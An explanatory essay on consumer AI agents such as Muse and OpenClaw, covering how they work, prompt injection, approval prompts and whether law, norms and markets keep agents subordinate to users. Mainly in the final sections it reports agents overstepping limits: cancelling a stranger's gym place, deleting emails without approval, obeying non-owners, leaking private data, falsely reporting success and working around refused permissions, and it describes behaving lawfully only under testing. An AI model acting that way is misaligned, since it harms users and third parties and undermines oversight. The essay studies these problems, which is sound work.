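# Personal AI agents: whether institutions, norms and markets can keep them safe and subordinate

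## Personal AI agents and the people involved

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for an individual user and has some choice over how. It may send messages, buy things, book travel or manage accounts. Software has long acted for people in small ways, such as paying the rent each month by standing order, but somebody had to fix each step in advance. An agent's user states a goal in ordinary language, and the software works out the steps.

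Such agents reached the general public in 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released one called Muse in the United States on 8 September, and within weeks millions of people had set it up. The winter before, a free program called OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, had drawn a large following among programmers. The word "agent" has an older meaning in law, where it refers to someone who acts for another person, such as a broker or estate agent. Agency law calls that other person the principal, while software makers call them the user.

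### How a chatbot becomes an agent

Current personal agents are built around a large language model, a program that its developer has trained on a very large amount of text to respond to input with more text. A bare chatbot is little more than such a model with a box to type in. It can name hotels in New York and explain how to reserve a room, but the user has to make the reservation.

The model needs tools to act. A tool is an ordinary piece of software, such as a web browser or a calendar, that the model uses by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a request to search the calendar for "New York" or click the button marked Reserve. A program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* describes one such arrangement, in which a layer of tools opens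 pages, fills in forms and sends messages, while a separate control process handles routing and logins. Because conventional software carries out every action, its programmers can make it refuse an action or wait for the user's approval, whatever the model has written.

Anyone can open a public web page, but email, shops and banks require a login, so the agent also needs stored credentials such as passwords, access keys and card numbers. It needs a memory too, because a model by itself retains nothing between conversations. Usually, the software writes notes to a file and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. OpenClaw keeps its memories in plain text files (Fortune, 2026), so the user can open and read them.

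These parts work together in a loop. The model receives the goal, writes a step, receives the result and writes another step, until the task is finished or the software stops it to consult the user. Unlike a chatbot, which produces one reply for each message, an agent may go through dozens of steps on a single instruction while the user is asleep or at work.

### One request, from instruction to payment

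Suppose a user writes to her agent, "Book a good hotel in New York." The request doesn't include dates or a price, and "good" might mean cheap, quiet, close to a meeting or well reviewed. The agent's software sends the model this request along with a list of the available tools and some notes from memory, e.g., that the user paid about $250 a night on her last two trips and complained of street noise.

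The model's first output is probably a request to search her calendar, which turns up a conference in Manhattan from 12 to 14 March. Its next request opens a travel site, and the software returns the text of the results page, which lists forty hotels with prices, star ratings and guests' reviews. The model then requests a map, cancellation terms and the full reviews of a few likely places. It chooses a hotel at $270 a night, or $810 for three nights before tax.

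So far the agent has only read things. To book the room, it has to enter the user's name, accept the hotel's terms and pay. This is a natural point for an approval, which is a person's consent to a particular action before the agent takes it. The agent sends the user the hotel's name, the dates and the total, and waits. When she agrees, the agent submits the form with a card number, the site sends the charge to her bank through a payment company, and a confirmation arrives in her inbox.

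The woman who wanted the room is the user. The provider is the firm that offers her the agent, and it may also be the developer that trained the model. Meta is both for Muse, while other providers pay to use a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The travel site is a platform, an online service on which the agent acts, with its own terms of use and commercial arrangements with hotels. The hotel, the payment company and the bank are counterparties, which means the agent deals with them. If the hotel later has an agent to answer enquiries, that agent will be a counterparty too. There are also people who took no part, such as a traveller who wanted the same room.

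### Muse, which Meta runs

Muse is an agent that its provider, Meta, runs from end to end. People text it in its own app or in WhatsApp. They can name it and give it an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can open a browser, fill in forms, send email, book travel, and negotiate to lower a bill or get more for a used car. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it makes unprompted suggestions. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, which also holds that user's data and credentials. Meta says Muse can use a stored password or card without the password or card number being visible to it.

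Meta has put a second system, called Sentinel, between Muse and the internet. Nothing leaves the virtual machine unless Sentinel lets it through, and Sentinel asks the user's permission before some actions. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, explains that Sentinel treats reading and writing separately, with permissions that expire, and that low-risk tasks go ahead while consequential ones wait for the user's approval. Meta's usual examples of consequential tasks are sending an email and making a purchase. Because reading and writing are separate, a user can let Muse read her mail without letting it send any.

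Muse needs the user's approval for each purchase, even if she has already connected the shop and saved a card, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reported at the British launch on 24 November. In the hotel example, Muse would stop at the payment page even if the user had linked the travel site months earlier. Once she agreed, she could pay through Link, a service of the payment company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the travel site never receives the real one. Afterwards she could check the purchase in an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Most of this is Meta's own account of how its safeguards should work, which is weaker evidence than a test of them.

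Muse is free for most uses, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 or $100 a month. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta also intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

### OpenClaw, which its users run

OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, which means the user runs it on her own equipment or account and no provider controls it. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under another name. He joined OpenAI the following February and left the project to a foundation. Anyone is free to copy and change the code. The user chooses a model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, connects OpenClaw to it, and talks to the agent through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. Fortune (2026) reported that people used it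 to clear their inboxes, reserve restaurant tables and check in for flights. Users can extend it with "skills", which are folders of instructions that anyone may write and share. Version 2.0 was released on 30 August 2026, and the announcement on the OpenClaw site credited 933 contributors, 569 of them new.

How often OpenClaw stops for approval depends largely on the user's settings. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, part of the project's documentation, lists five modes for commands on the user's own computer:

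- "deny" blocks every command.
- "allowlist" runs only commands on a list that the user has approved.
- "ask" runs those and prompts the user about anything else.
- "auto" sends anything off the list to an automatic reviewer before it troubles a human.
- "full" runs everything without a prompt.

If a command needs approval and the software cannot show the prompt, it refuses the command by default. A user who finds the prompts tiresome can turn them all off with a single command, using a setting the developers call "YOLO mode". These modes govern commands on the computer, so a hotel payment in a browser window might never trigger a prompt. Messages are restricted even less. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and messaging services, whereas Muse checks with the user before it sends an email.

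OpenClaw's developers describe its default settings as conservative. That seems fair for outsiders, since on most channels a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. There is less protection inside the installation, where version 2.0 stores passwords unencrypted on disk and the sandbox, a sealed area for running untrusted code, is off until the user switches it on. The security guidance on the OpenClaw site is written for installations with a single trusted operator. One of the project's maintainers warned early on that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to run a command line.

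Meta can change the rules for every copy of Muse overnight, but nobody can do that for OpenClaw, because each installation has the settings its owner chose or forgot about.

### How many people use them

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, which is the best public figure available. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reported the same number. According to Osmonbekov's account of the call, Zuckerberg also said that a quarter of those people used Muse daily, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase was more than $200. Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week. By 9 November the total had passed 11 million, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026), and Meta had launched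 Muse in Mexico, Singapore and Japan. Muse reached the EU in December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

However, setting up a free account takes little effort and is weak evidence of regular use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal data a few weeks after the launch, that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. A quarter of Zuckerberg's 10 million would be 2.5 million daily users. The figures probably come from different dates and do not fit together exactly, but both point to a few million regular users in North America that autumn, well short of 11 million.

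OpenClaw installations are harder to count because no provider keeps a register of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in mid-February that the project had collected 196,000 stars in under three months on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By 2 March it had 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, and some people starred the project without installing it, while others installed it without starring it.

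There is little evidence beyond these two products. Ingham cites a survey of 1,000 British small business owners, published in September, in which only 5 per cent regularly used AI tools that act on their own, though 70 per cent felt confident with generative AI. She also cites a forecast by Gartner, a research company, that agents will complete a fifth of all e-commerce transactions by 2030, which would require many more users than anyone has counted so far.

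### Text from strangers, and the protocols that carry it

In the hotel example, the model received the hotels' descriptions and the guests' reviews in the same stream of text as the user's request, so anyone who can write on that page can try to give the model instructions. A dishonest hotel might add a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to report that every other hotel is full. Placing text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow someone other than its user, is called prompt injection. The Main Thread's *Guardrails and safety layers for LLM applications* ranks it as the hardest of five threats to software built on language models, and the only one with no complete fix, because the model cannot distinguish its operator's instructions from the attacker's. A chatbot that follows injected instructions gives a bad answer, but an agent with access to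 a card and an inbox may make a payment or forward a private letter. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that such attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before its launch.

Much of an agent's work still consists of operating websites built for people, which is slow and error-prone. Protocols let agents connect to services more directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. A travel site that adopts it publishes a list of functions, such as "search rooms" and "reserve room", with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. Any compatible agent can then call those functions. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and other agents send it tasks and receive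 results. For example, a user's agent might ask a hotel's agent for a late checkout. Neither protocol can guarantee that the text an agent receives is truthful, and either can carry prompt injection.

Meta is developing another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including the shopping-software company Shopify and the retailer Walmart. It will define how consumers' agents deal securely with businesses' agents. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts that she expected agents to eventually stop navigating websites the way people do. She also expected adoption to be uneven because some businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers.

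### The question

In August 2026 Willison (2026) published a message that an OpenClaw agent had sent its user while working on an Australian gym's booking site. The agent had discovered that the site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the spot of the person at the head of a waiting list, and the cancellation went through. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told the user. The person who lost their place had no dealings with the agent and no way of knowing about it.

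Little is at stake in a gym class, but the same combination of access, persistence and indifference to third parties is more worrying in software that millions of people have connected to their inboxes and bank cards. Human agents such as brokers, lawyers and travel agents face similar temptations, but they mostly stay within bounds because the law can punish them, their colleagues and neighbours would think less of them, and they want to keep their customers. Can law, norms and markets also restrain millions of personal AI agents, and if not, what else could?

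## What it means for an agent to be subordinate

A personal AI agent is subordinate to its user if it meets four conditions. It acts within limits she has set, such as a spending cap or a list of accounts. She can inspect what it has done. She can correct or dismiss it. It does not serve anyone else against her, whether its provider, an advertiser or a stranger who has hidden instructions on a web page.

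The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June 2026, contains nearly the same list. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) quotes the draft's description of an agent that acts for a user in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft also forbids such an agent to benefit at the user's expense, or to act against her directions or reasonable expectations. The rule has to cover reasonable expectations because few people spell out every limit. The woman who asked for a good hotel in New York never ruled out a suite at $2,000 a night, but an agent that booked one would still have gone beyond what she authorised.

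People seem to want roughly this arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 everyday and work scenarios, found that respondents would let an AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

### Obedience, loyalty, lawfulness and safety

Suppose the same user comes home from New York and tells her agent to claim, falsely, that the room had bedbugs, so that the hotel will refund her $810. An agent that sends the claim is obedient and subordinate. It is even loyal, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word, because it acts for its principal's benefit and according to her instructions. But it has helped defraud the hotel, so it is neither lawful nor safe, if "safe" means harmless to other people as well as to the user.

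An agent that declines to send a user's complaint to a hotel is disobedient but still subordinate, provided it tells her that it has declined. She can then write the complaint herself or find another agent. The agent that declined would stop being subordinate if it pretended to send the complaint or secretly reported her to the hotel.

A lawful agent can fail her in other ways. Suppose a hotel chain pays the provider a commission, and the agent picks the chain's $330 room over an equally good one at $270. This may well be legal if the provider mentioned commissions somewhere in its terms. The agent has arguably obeyed her too, since she asked for a good hotel and got one. But it isn't subordinate, because it cost her an extra $180 over three nights for someone else's benefit.

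An over-eager agent has the opposite fault. It books a room at $340 a night when she told it to spend no more than $300, because she will save more than the difference on taxis. Its sums may be right and it may be loyal, but it has exceeded her limit. Subordination is also different from safety. An agent that books the wrong week by mistake does harm but is still subordinate. If it keeps checking prices after she has switched it off, it is insubordinate, even though this harms nobody. A lawful agent can also be unsafe. It may break no law by reserving rooms in ten hotels with free cancellation and cancelling nine the night before, but other travellers will have found those hotels full.

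### When the user cannot do without it

Now suppose she has let one agent run her calendar, bills and correspondence for three years. She can delete it at any time, but it holds the only usable record of her renewals and commitments, and she has forgotten how she used to manage them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegation, explains that as an agent takes more initiative and people get used to it, they rely on its judgement and may lose their own competence at the task. Keeping the final decision may not help her much, because, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out, having the final choice over what an AI has produced does not by itself give a person control over the resulting action. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, describes a user who still formally authorises everything but has come to approve decisions after they have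 been made.

The ability to dismiss an agent should count only if the user can manage without that agent. Someone who cannot do their own taxes depends on accountants in general, but they can change accountants by sending their files to a new one. If nobody else can read the files, the old accountant has power over them. Similarly, an agent can be subordinate to a user who depends on agents in general, even if the loss of skill is regrettable, but not to a user who depends on that particular agent. As a remedy, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose a right to move one's preferences, history and agent profile to a competing firm (*Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). That wouldn't help if every available agent had the same defect, which is one way a gradual loss of human influence might begin.

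### When it serves her past tastes too well

A different agent learns that the user likes quiet hotels at about $250 a night and books one every time. She is never disappointed, but because she no longer compares neighbourhoods, she never finds out that she would have preferred a livelier one. Bartholomew and Becher warn that a shopping agent which learns from past purchases risks becoming "a machine for freezing the self", because people form their tastes partly by shopping. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) similarly distinguishes preferences that a person can state in advance from those she constructs by seeing the options. On this account, delegation works best when preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and little is at stake. A flight on a fixed date fits that description much better than a holiday.

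*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that agents built on language models made people's choices less distinctive and less varied. Personalising the agent may make this worse, since software that always picks the option someone is most likely to choose will gradually drop the others they sometimes choose. People who book for themselves also return to the same hotel for years, though, and they sometimes resist being predictable. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, cites an experiment in which travellers who were told that their choices could be predicted deliberately chose trips that did not match their stated preferences. But an agent that books trips overnight gives its user no such warning.

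The agent in this example meets all four conditions. Goodman, who quotes the passage about freezing the self, accepts that the problem would arise "even with the most faithful and interoperable agent". Adding a fifth condition, that the agent should help its user to develop, would make it less subordinate, because it could then override her stated tastes for the good of her character. She can at least choose when to use it. Bartholomew and Becher want every shopping agent to have an off button for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts and boycotts.

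An agent that follows a user's tastes may not be subordinate to her if those tastes are not really hers. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), personalisation made an agent appear to represent its user, while its training data and its developer's later choices guided it in important ways. A user cannot inspect this influence, and if the developer profits from it, the agent may be serving someone else against her interests.

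### Shared law or shared values

Subordination does not protect a hotel when a guest orders her agent to lie to it. One remedy is to give agents good values, so that they refuse. The economist Robin Hanson argued against this aim in the blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, written long before today's agents existed. He had asked a class of students what robots they would like in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values.

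Hanson suggested thinking instead about how to choose a country to move to. People would want somewhere they could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for short, sickly inhabitants or consult a survey of their values. By the same reasoning, robots should be as capable as possible and law-abiding. If they get what they want mainly through trade that both sides accept, what they want matters little. Even if robots far surpassed people, humans could live like retirees abroad, provided that the law protecting human property was the same law the robots used to keep the peace among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson added that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently.

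Commenters on the original post raised two objections. One was that engineers who can make a robot obey the law can presumably give it other values too, such as non-violence, so they need not stop at law. The other was that law restrains the powerful only while nobody is powerful enough to ignore it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, agrees that shared values would be better in principle, since an economy devoted above all to pleasing you would serve you better than one that merely traded with you. But it argues that outsiders cannot check values. It is hard to find out whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed standard. Simple rules are easier for outsiders to verify. The reply acknowledges that this argument fails if a single AI quickly comes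 to control everything.

Hanson's robots pursue their own ends, like immigrants, whereas a personal agent is more like an employee. His argument therefore applies better to the people an agent deals with than to its user. A hotel doesn't need to share the values of a guest's agent as long as the agent pays and tells the truth. The guest needs more than that, because the agent can send her to a more expensive hotel without breaking any law.

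### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues turn the preference for law into a design requirement. A "law-following AI" is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law for her. Its opposite is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal more than it helped her. Agency law already obliges human agents to obey only lawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values because laws come from a democratic process, while a developer's values are those of a small group of people, and because courts can settle what a law means. They also expect demand for henchmen, because many ordinary people might not mind an agent that broke the law for them in small ways. Their case is strongest for governments, and they are unsure where else the law should require law-following AI.

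When O'Keefe proposed an earlier version in *Law-Following AI 1*, a commenter objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That might be true if the AI followed everybody's preferences, but a personal agent follows one person's, and the guest who wants her $810 back would prefer that the law on fraud didn't apply.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises harder problems. An agent that keeps to the letter of the law may find loopholes, but one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. Laws also lag behind social change, and they conflict across borders. Worse, an agent might show "performative compliance", behaving lawfully in tests and differently once supervision weakens. Rules would then lose much of their advantage,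 which is that outsiders can check whether an agent follows them, because testing before release would be less reliable. Outsiders could still check what the agent had done if somebody kept a record.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a concern that automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Some participants feared that placing legal duties on the AI itself would draw attention away from its developer. Others thought such duties unworkable without some rights, such as a right to appeal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legal concepts like intent may not suit AI systems. These problems are serious for a new category of legal actor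 but much less serious for a consumer product, because a developer can train an agent to decline an obvious fraud before anyone has decided whether software can have legal duties.

### Six premises

The case that law, norms and markets can keep personal agents subordinate and harmless to others rests on six premises.

1. A user can limit her agent's authority and withdraw it. This is false if agents regularly exceed their scope despite well-designed controls, or keep acting after dismissal. A slower failure would count too, in which permission for one purpose gradually stretches to cover others, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes.

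2. The agent serves its user. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, warn that agents may put the commercial interests of developers or platforms first, often without disclosure. A few such cases would not sink the premise. It fails if the practice is common and neither competition nor a legal duty of loyalty can stop it.

3. Someone can trace each act to a party who bears its cost. The person who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list had no way of knowing whom to blame. If that is typical, the premise is false. It also fails if agents can easily shed their identities. Chaffer and colleagues describe an agent that keeps its money and abilities but discards its liabilities, much as a fraudster abandons a shell company.

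4. Facing that cost, developers and users choose restraint. The contrary evidence would be firms that pay for their agents' mistakes and go on removing safeguards, or users who have an expensive accident and still turn off the approval prompts. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes one discouraging sign: an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe has not come true.

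5. Norms and public rules bind those who would not choose restraint, such as a person who runs a self-hosted henchman. Perfect compliance is unnecessary, as it is on the roads. But if a small number of people out of reach of the rules can do serious harm with their agents, the premise fails.

6. What holds for each agent holds for many together. Ten thousand agents might each stay within budget and break no law while holding ten hotel rooms apiece. If harms of that kind are serious, and no restraint on individual agents prevents them, this premise is false even if the other five are true.

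## Limits, approval and revocation

The user in the hotel example can set the limits that premise 1 relies on in several ways. She could apply least privilege, the principle that software should have only the access its task requires. Her agent needs to read her calendar and use the travel site, but not to open her bank account or delete her email. She could put a spending cap of $1,000 on the card, enough for the room and its taxes but not for a suite at $2,000 a night. A time limit would end the agent's permission at midnight, and an approval rule would require her consent before it paid. She could also revoke its authority at any point.

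How reliable these limits are depends on where they are enforced. If the bank enforces a $1,000 spending cap, it declines a $2,000 charge whatever the model has written. If the user has only typed "don't spend more than $1,000", the model will probably comply, but the instruction alone can't block a charge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, warns that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

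Giving an agent only the access it needs, known as least privilege, takes some effort. By default, an OpenClaw agent on someone's own computer can reach every file, password and service there (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). To limit this access, the user has to put the agent on a separate machine and grant access one service at a time, for example by letting it read her calendar but not change it. Credentials with built-in limits on what they permit would make this easier. Agents can also try to get more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked the company's model, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

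### Who has to act

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to the hotel, they look roughly like this:

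| The user's role | How the room gets booked |
|---|---|
| Operator | She plans the trip and makes the booking, and calls on the agent for help such as a summary of reviews. |
| Collaborator | She and the agent share the work, and she can take over any part of it. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks about her preferences along the way. |
| Approver | The agent does everything except the steps that need her consent, such as payment. |
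| Observer | The agent books the room. She can watch, or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. One agent can also work at different levels for different actions. Muse's user is an approver for purchases, while the user of OpenClaw in "full" mode is an observer of whatever commands the agent runs.

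In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents at the top of the scale. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, which OpenClaw in "full" mode arguably does already. For values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, they asked how the benefits and risks would change as a person gave up more control. Some benefits grew, including convenience and efficiency, but errors also compounded over longer chains of steps, and the agent could do more damage before anyone noticed. An agent given access to a bank account for shopping, for instance, could also empty it. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit that required it, so they favour agents that leave some control with a person.

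Their evidence came from product marketing and earlier research, not from counts of accidents. "Some control" could mean anything from approving each click to having an off switch. An obvious objection to approving each click is that it defeats the purpose of having an agent, because a user who must consent to every search and page might as well book the room herself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that a person only needs to be able to intervene when it matters.

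Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some of its critics partly agree. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve one routine step after another lose the attention and skill they need to catch a bad one. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called the irony of automation. Neither side defends constant approval. They disagree about whether people will still supervise well when asked for approval less often, which researchers can measure.

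### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic studied autonomy in millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for those with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

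That may be true of programmers, who are often at their desks while the agent works and can run the code to test it. It is less convincing for someone whose agent books travel overnight. Anthropic acknowledges that the experienced users may also have interrupted more because they were attempting harder tasks.

A later experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is the usual sign of approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless prompts stop reading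 them.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than people working on their own files. But people also turn the prompts off when their own files are at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

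Most of these people write software. Yan tested 113 Americans who don't write software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions; 11 were part of the job and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to approve or block all 18 actions blocked about 60 per cent of the unwanted ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. That group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions.

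The standing rules failed because they rarely determined in advance whether the assistant could act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked every unwanted reading of messages and bank records without hindering the job, but only ten of the 35 people in that group chose it. The group felt as much in control as the other participants.

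Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and a traveller may be glad of a $12 insurance policy she hadn't thought of. Still, the result looks much like the slower failure of premise 1, with the user consenting at each step.

### Asking less often

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, ten of them high-stakes, such as payments, and gets 0.5 per cent of each kind wrong. In a year it will make about 18 high-stakes errors and 164 low-stakes ones. If it asks the user to approve every action, and she clicks through quickly and catches 30 per cent of the errors, she misses about 13 high-stakes errors and 115 low-stakes ones. If it asks only about the ten high-stakes actions, and she reads those requests properly and catches 90 per cent of the errors, she misses about two high-stakes errors, but all 164 low-stakes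 ones go through.

The total number of missed errors has risen from about 128 to 166, but she is better off as long as a high-stakes error harms her more than four and a half times as much as a low-stakes one. That seems likely if the high-stakes error is a payment to the wrong person and the low-stakes one is a misspelt calendar entry. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, in which the safest policy was to ask about only some actions.

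The 90 per cent is the doubtful figure in this example. Yan's experiment included a third group, for whom an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked about 54 per cent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the 60 per cent blocked by participants who saw all 18, even though it had fewer harmless prompts to distract it. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over weeks of use. But if the user in the example catches 30 per cent of errors however often the agent asks, asking less only lets more errors through. If she does no better than Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, she will miss about 15 of the 18 high-stakes errors even with ten prompts a day.

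It may work better to change what the agent asks people to approve. Users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of requests to take a single action but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted, although the agent may not keep to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest letting the agent finish a batch of work before a person reviews it, and planting known errors to check whether the reviewer is paying attention. They also recommend shifts and rotations for reviewers, which would help a company but not a person supervising their own agent.

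Another option is to have software do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The model in Yan's study flagged all seven unwanted actions, along with three false alarms, but people then approved nearly half of what it had flagged. Blocking the flagged actions automatically would have protected them better. Anthropic made its check the default for individual subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

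An automated check is probably better than a tired person, but it catches different mistakes. It can recognize that a command to delete a database is dangerous, but it may not notice a booking for the wrong week, because only the user knows which week she meant. The check also shifts some authority to the provider, which decides what counts as risky. In the hotel example, the sensible arrangement might be an automated check on everything, a spending cap at the bank, and one question to the user about the dates and the price.

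### When agents go past their limits

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this kind of instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time it started deleting emails without her approval. TechBriefly (2026) reported that more than 200 were lost.

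The cause seems to have been an ordinary technical limit. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a long session fills the space, the software replaces older material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the test one, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost her instruction during compaction. In a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

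This is one person's account of an early version of a program, but few users know more about such failures than Yue. The approval rule existed only as text, and the agent was technically able to delete emails. If she had given it read-only access to the inbox, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

At about the same time, Shapira and colleagues ran a broader test. They set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a chat server and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The resulting eleven case studies include several kinds of failure:

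- Agents obeyed people who were not their owners. One handed over a list of 124 emails to someone with no right to it.
- They disclosed private information, including a bank account number and medical details that the researchers had invented for the test.
- They took drastic steps to solve small problems. One agent, which a stranger had asked to keep a secret, disabled its owner's email setup to get rid of a single message.
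- They reported success when they had failed. The message in question was still on the mail server.

The agent that disabled the email setup had asked for confirmation more than once, but it asked the stranger, who said yes. An approval rule is therefore of little use unless the software also checks who is approving.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Their agents also resisted some attacks. The researchers deliberately left out most technical restrictions, so the results show more about agents without least privilege than about agents with it.

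However, restricting access does not by itself keep an agent to its task. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. When someone refused a permission, the agents tended to look for workarounds. The agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation on the Australian gym's website also used only the access the site gave it.

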